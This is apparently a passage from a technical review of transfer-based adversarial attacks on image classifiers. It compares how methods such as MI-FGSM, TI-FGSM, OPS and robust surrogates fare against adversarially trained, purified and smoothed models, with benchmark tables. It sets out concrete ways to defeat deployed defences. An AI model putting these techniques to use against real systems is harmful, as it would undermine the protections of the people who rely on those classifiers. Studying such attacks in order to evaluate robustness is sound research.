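Finally, the test has to be hard enough to reveal differences between attacks. Suya and colleagues found that almost all attacks on undefended models had success rates near 100% with a generous budget of 16/255. When they halved the budget to 8/255, success against Inception-v3 could fall below 60%, and the attacks ranked differently. They recommend including small budgets, targeted attacks and adversarially trained models in any comparison.

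## Do refined perturbations transfer to defended models?

How well a refined perturbation transfers depends mainly on how the target is defended. Between 2017 and 2021, better multi-step attacks raised success rates against models defended by ensemble adversarial training from around 10% to over 90%. The same attacks still fail on most images when the target was trained on PGD perturbations.

### Ensemble adversarial training

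Ensemble adversarial training resisted the transfer attacks of 2017. Tramèr and colleagues generated perturbations on networks that weren't used in the training and recorded the highest error rate that any of several attacks caused. This rate was 44.4% for the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 and 27.0% for the defended version. The defended network misclassified 20.2% of clean images, so the worst attack, FGSM, added only about 7 percentage points. The iterative attacks transferred less well.

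With momentum, the iterative attack transferred better than the single-step one, but most attacks still failed. Dong and colleagues attacked the same three defended networks from four undefended surrogates, again leaving out images that were misclassified before perturbation. The average success rate was about 11% for FGSM, 7% for I-FGSM and 17% for I-FGSM with momentum.

In 2019, four of the seven people behind the momentum attack proposed TI-FGSM, the translation-invariant attack, specifically for defended targets. They argued that defended models base their decisions on different regions of an image than undefended ones do, so a perturbation shouldn't depend too closely on where the surrogate looks. The attacker could average the gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image. If the surrogate reacts to a shifted image much as it does to the original, each copy's gradient is roughly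 the original gradient, shifted back. The weighted sum of all these is a convolution, which needs only one gradient per step:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $W$ is a smoothing kernel, typically a Gaussian of 15 by 15 pixels.

Smoothing the gradient might matter more than taking extra steps. Suppose each pixel's gradient on the surrogate is the sum of a fine-grained part, randomly 5 or −5, and a broad part of 1 shared across the region. The defended target responds only to the broad part. The gradient's sign follows the fine-grained part, so half the pixels move the wrong way for the target and the effects cancel out. More steps don't help if the gradient keeps the same composition. Averaging over 225 pixels shrinks the fine-grained part to a typical size of 0.33 but leaves the broad part at 1,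 so nearly every sign then matches the broad part.

The gains on real networks were large. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked the same three defended networks from four single surrogates with a budget of 16 intensity levels. Ten steps of I-FGSM succeeded on an average of 10.7% of images across the twelve pairs of surrogate and defended network. Randomly resizing the input raised this to 15.1%, and adding smoothing and momentum raised it to 53.6%, still with ten steps. Using all four surrogates together raised it to 78.1%. The strongest attack they tested also blanked out random pixels before computing each gradient and ran for 50 steps. With four surrogates, it fooled the defended networks on 96.2% of images.

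They then tried the same perturbed images on three networks trained on PGD perturbations. The attack that had reached 96.2% succeeded on only 9.7% to 11.3% of images, and no other attack exceeded 12.6%. Two of the networks contain layers that remove noise from the internal features, but the one without them resisted equally well, so PGD training seems to explain the resistance. Results on ensemble adversarial training are little help in predicting how an attack will do against a model with this stronger training.

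### Small steps and large steps

Xie and colleagues also varied the step size from 1.6 to 16 intensity levels, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and an attack that combined momentum, resizing and smoothing. Large steps worked better against undefended targets, but small steps worked better against networks with ensemble adversarial training. On the undefended targets, the average success rate was 6.9 points higher with 50 iterations than with ten.

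They suggest that the surrogate's loss surface is similar enough to an undefended target's for even a crude search to find a good point, but less similar to a defended target's, so the attacker has to search more finely. Smaller steps do allow a finer search. With steps of 16, the whole budget, a pixel can only end up unchanged or 16 levels above or below its original value, unless it reaches black or white. But Xie and colleagues did not measure how similar the loss surfaces were, and they compared step sizes on only one surrogate.

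With small steps, the success rate on the defended networks first rose with the number of steps and then fell, which looks like overfitting to the surrogate. Blanking out random pixels largely prevented the fall, and the success rate was then 15.5 percentage points higher with 200 steps than with ten. Extra steps therefore helped against this defence, as long as something kept the gradient from becoming too specific to the surrogate.

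### How many errors come from the attack?

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which computes perturbations on an undefended ResNet-50, includes five other defences. The adversarially trained model uses the method of Wong and colleagues, FGSM training from a random start. HGD places a denoising network in front of the classifier and trains it to restore the classifier's internal features to what they would be for the clean image. NRP is a purifier whose training needs no class labels. The other two are randomised smoothing and DiffPure. The table gives error rates in per cent:

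| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.0 | 8.8 | 26.8 | 53.1 | 15.8 |
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| MI-FGSM with smoothed gradients | 41.7 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 86.7 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| LTP (one pass) | 41.1 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
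| GE-AdvGAN (one pass) | 41.2 | 73.5 | 36.0 | 59.8 | 45.3 |
| Lowest under any untargeted attack, rounded | 38 | 1 | 26 | 15 | 8 |

FGSM beats I-FGSM in all five columns, but chance could easily explain its leads of three images out of 1,000 on the adversarially trained model and six on the smoothed classifier. Its leads of 108 images on NRP and 71 on DiffPure are much less likely to be due to chance. With momentum, the multi-step attack beats FGSM on every defence except DiffPure, though by only six images on each of the adversarially trained model and the smoothed classifier.

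The benchmark's rate of 40% includes images that the model misclassifies without any attack, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many there are. Wong and colleagues' ImageNet model for a budget of 2/255 misclassified about 39% of clean images. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the same clean error rate for their own adversarially trained ResNet-50. If the benchmark's model is similar, FGSM and I-FGSM had almost no effect on it.

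However, error rates from other sets of images can be misleading. In its developers' tests, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier misclassified about 32% of clean ImageNet images, but its error rate under I-FGSM in the benchmark is only 8.7%. The benchmark must use easier images or a different set-up.

The benchmark's own results give a better estimate of clean error rates. Perturbations seldom correct a model's mistakes, so a defence's clean error rate is unlikely to be much higher than its lowest error rate under any attack. This suggests clean error rates of at most about 38% for adversarial training, 26% for smoothing and 8% for DiffPure. Several weak attacks gave similar figures for each of these defences. The estimates for HGD and NRP are less reliable because each depends on a single generator that did unusually badly. The next-lowest rates are 5.9% for HGD and 27.7% for NRP.

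An attack that raises a model's error rate from $b$ on clean images to $s$ fools roughly a share $(s-b)/(1-b)$ of the images the model would otherwise classify correctly. For the adversarially trained model ($b = 38.4\%$), that share is 3% for FGSM, 2% for I-FGSM, 15% for MEF and 37% for OPS. For the smoothed classifier ($b = 26.2\%$), it is under 1% for FGSM, 20% for MEF and 59% for OPS. If the true clean error rates are lower, all these shares are somewhat higher.

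### Differences between the defences

Multi-step attacks have improved considerably against models defended by adversarial training or randomised smoothing, but most still fail on most images. One-pass generators do worse. LTP, for example, transfers very well to undefended models, but it fooled the adversarially trained model and the smoothed model on only about 4% of the images each would otherwise have classified correctly.

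Targeted attacks confirm this, and clean errors barely affect their scores because a model almost never assigns a clean image to the attacker's chosen class. L2T, the strongest targeted attack on undefended models, produced the chosen class for only 0.2% of images on the adversarially trained model and for none on the smoothed classifier. The one-pass generator M3D reached 0.2% and 0.4%, respectively. OPS is a strange exception, with 45.2% on the adversarially trained model but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. The 45.2% may reflect a scoring error, since all other targeted attacks stayed below 0.5% on the adversarially trained model.

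HGD offers almost no protection against recent attacks. OPS fooled it on 98.1% of images and LTP on 97.3%, about the same as on undefended convolutional networks, and L2T's targeted attack succeeded on 86.8%. HGD had looked like the strongest of the five defences because FGSM and I-FGSM fooled it on fewer than 9% of images. Whether an attack succeeds against HGD does not depend on whether it refines the perturbation for each image.

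NRP is also vulnerable to the best untargeted attacks, but the generators' results varied more, with LTP reaching 69.8% and DSVA only 15.3%. Targeted attacks mostly failed on NRP, with L2T at 2.7%.

DiffPure is the only one of the five on which FGSM still beat I-FGSM with momentum. FGSM's perturbations are larger, so more of them may survive the noise that DiffPure adds. The pattern's scale seems to matter too. Smoothing the gradient raised the error rate from 13.3% to 32.3%, and PI-FGSM, which spreads excess changes over neighbouring pixels, reached 38.3%. Broad patterns are stronger than fine ones in natural images, so a diffusion model is probably more likely to keep a broad perturbation as part of the picture. GE-AdvGAN reached 45.3% in one pass, slightly more than MEF's 44.3% in ten steps, while OPS reached 88.9%.

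Adding smoothing to MI-FGSM lowered the average success rate on the seven undefended models other than ResNet-50 from 34.3% to 31.1%, but raised the average on the five defences from 31.5% to 37.7%. An attacker who tunes an attack on undefended models could therefore reject the version that works better on defended ones.

### Transfer to stronger robust models

The benchmark's adversarially trained model uses a method from 2020, and the benchmark's perturbation budget of 16/255 is large. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested attacks at 4/255 on nine ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard, including the three then ranked highest. It counts an attack as successful only if the model's prediction changes, so mistakes on unperturbed images don't inflate the success rates.

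They first compared an undefended ResNet-50 with a PGD-trained one, using an undefended surrogate. LGV, which attacks a series of networks collected by training the surrogate further, fooled the undefended model on 90.1% of images and the robust one on less than 3%. Against the top-ranked model, a large Swin transformer (Swin-L), no transfer-only attack succeeded on more than 1.2% of images. White-box AutoAttack succeeded on 26.0%, so effective perturbations existed within the budget.

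Larger budgets helped more than extra steps. On the robust ResNet-50, MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 1.5% at a budget of 4/255 to 3.5% at 8/255 and 10.5% at 16/255. When Djilani and colleagues increased the steps from 10 to 50 at the largest budget, MI-FGSM gained about 2 points, to 12.7%, and the other iterative attacks gained 0.8 to 3.1 points. On Swin-L, the same increase changed no attack's success rate by more than 0.7 points, and several did slightly worse. These tests don't include FGSM or plain I-FGSM, so they measure the value of further refinement rather than the difference between one step and ten.

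Among the five attacks built on FGSM, TI-FGSM had the lowest success rate on the undefended ResNet-50 but the highest on eight of the nine robust targets. This supports the idea that robust models respond mainly to broader patterns. TI-FGSM did worst of the five on the ninth target, which combines a robust network with an undefended one. This model ranked second under AutoAttack, but its undefended part seems to have made it easier to fool with perturbations made on an undefended surrogate. MI-FGSM fooled it on 2.0% of images but fooled Swin-L on only 0.6%.

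Querying the target helped more than any of these refinements. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate but can query the target up to 1,000 times per image, succeeded on 16.1% of images against the robust ResNet-50 and 8.7% against Swin-L.

### Robust surrogates

If defended and undefended models respond to different patterns, an attacker could look for a surrogate that is itself defended. Djilani and colleagues compared an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with a robust network of the same architecture. The table gives success rates at 4/255, in per cent, with the ordinary surrogate first and the robust one second:

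| Target | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | TI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 51.6 / 16.0 | 61.2 / 16.5 | 41.5 / 8.5 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 1.0 / 12.4 | 1.3 / 12.5 | 2.0 / 12.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, robust | 0.6 / 9.7 | 0.7 / 9.7 | 1.2 / 7.3 |
| Robust and undefended networks combined | 2.0 / 7.6 | 2.5 / 7.5 | 2.1 / 5.1 |
| Swin-L, robust | 0.5 / 8.9 | 0.7 / 9.0 | 1.2 / 6.8 |

With the same ten steps and the same budget, changing the surrogate made MI-FGSM about 17 times as successful on Swin-L. This matched Square Attack's success rate without querying the target. Across eleven attacks and four robust targets, robust surrogates raised the success rate by about 6.5 points on average.

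With a robust surrogate, more elaborate gradients helped little. VMI-FGSM computes six gradients per step and MI-FGSM computes one, but their results on robust targets were nearly identical. Smoothing gave worse results on the three largest targets. A robust surrogate's gradient already consists mainly of the broad part from the earlier example, so smoothing has little left to remove and only blurs useful detail.

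Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images. Robust targets had gradients more similar to those of robust surrogates, even when their architectures were very different. LGV provides further evidence. It gained little from a robust starting model, and its extra training had destroyed the surrogate's robustness, leaving it with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

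Awad and colleagues found an even larger effect with weaker defences and a larger budget. They adversarially trained 36 architectures with a budget of 2/255, then chose four small ones as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack, MIG, uses momentum and averages gradients along a path from a black image to the current one. With a budget of 16/255, the targets kept the following average accuracies on 2,000 images:

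| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained models of the kinds used as targets classify roughly 59% to 69% of clean images correctly. Perturbations made on ordinary surrogates therefore lowered the targets' accuracy by roughly 15 to 20 points, and those made on adversarially trained surrogates lowered it by about 50. Awad and colleagues attribute the larger drop to features that robust models share. Maps of which pixels influenced a decision illustrate this explanation but don't test it. They showed one adversarially trained network relying on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while its ordinary counterpart relied more on feather texture and patches of background.

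Against undefended targets, robust surrogates did much worse than ordinary ones in *RobustBlack*, but better in the experiments by Awad and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the surrogates differed in how robust they were. Awad and colleagues' four surrogates kept only 7% to 14% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255. Slightly altered copies of the robust surrogate in *RobustBlack* kept about 52% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. A mildly robust network may have lost some of its fine-grained features but kept enough in common with ordinary models for its perturbations to fool both defended and undefended targets. The different attack budgets, 16/255 and 4/255, may also have contributed.

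### Is the surrogate more important than the number of steps?

Against PGD-trained models, the choice of surrogate matters more than the number of steps. Taking five times as many steps on an undefended surrogate raised MI-FGSM's success rate on Swin-L from 3.4% to 3.6% at 16/255. Switching to a robust surrogate raised it from 0.5% to 8.9% at 4/255. Against older defences, PAR-AdvGAN also gained more from a transformer surrogate than from extra passes.

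The 2026 benchmark also tested DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect how real images of each class are distributed. DRA gave error rates of 70.8% on the adversarially trained model, compared with 40.6% for MI-FGSM on the ordinary ResNet-50, 85.7% on the smoothed classifier (compared with 27.4%) and 75.3% on DiffPure (compared with 13.3%). Its error rates on the first two models were the highest of any attack in the benchmark.

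Attacks can also transfer to defended models without a special surrogate. OPS used the ordinary ResNet-50 and beat DRA on HGD, NRP and DiffPure. It outperformed MI-FGSM because it computes gradients on varied inputs, and it still used the usual ten steps. Smoothing and varied inputs also let attacks from undefended surrogates overcome most of the defence provided by ensemble adversarial training.

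An attacker may also have to choose a surrogate without knowing whether the target is defended. In *RobustBlack*, switching to the robust surrogate cut MI-FGSM's success on the undefended ResNet-50 from 51.6% to 16.0%, a far larger change in percentage points than the gain on any robust target. Mildly robust surrogates might avoid this trade-off, but Awad and colleagues have shown this only at a budget of 16/255 and on targets that were also only mildly robust.
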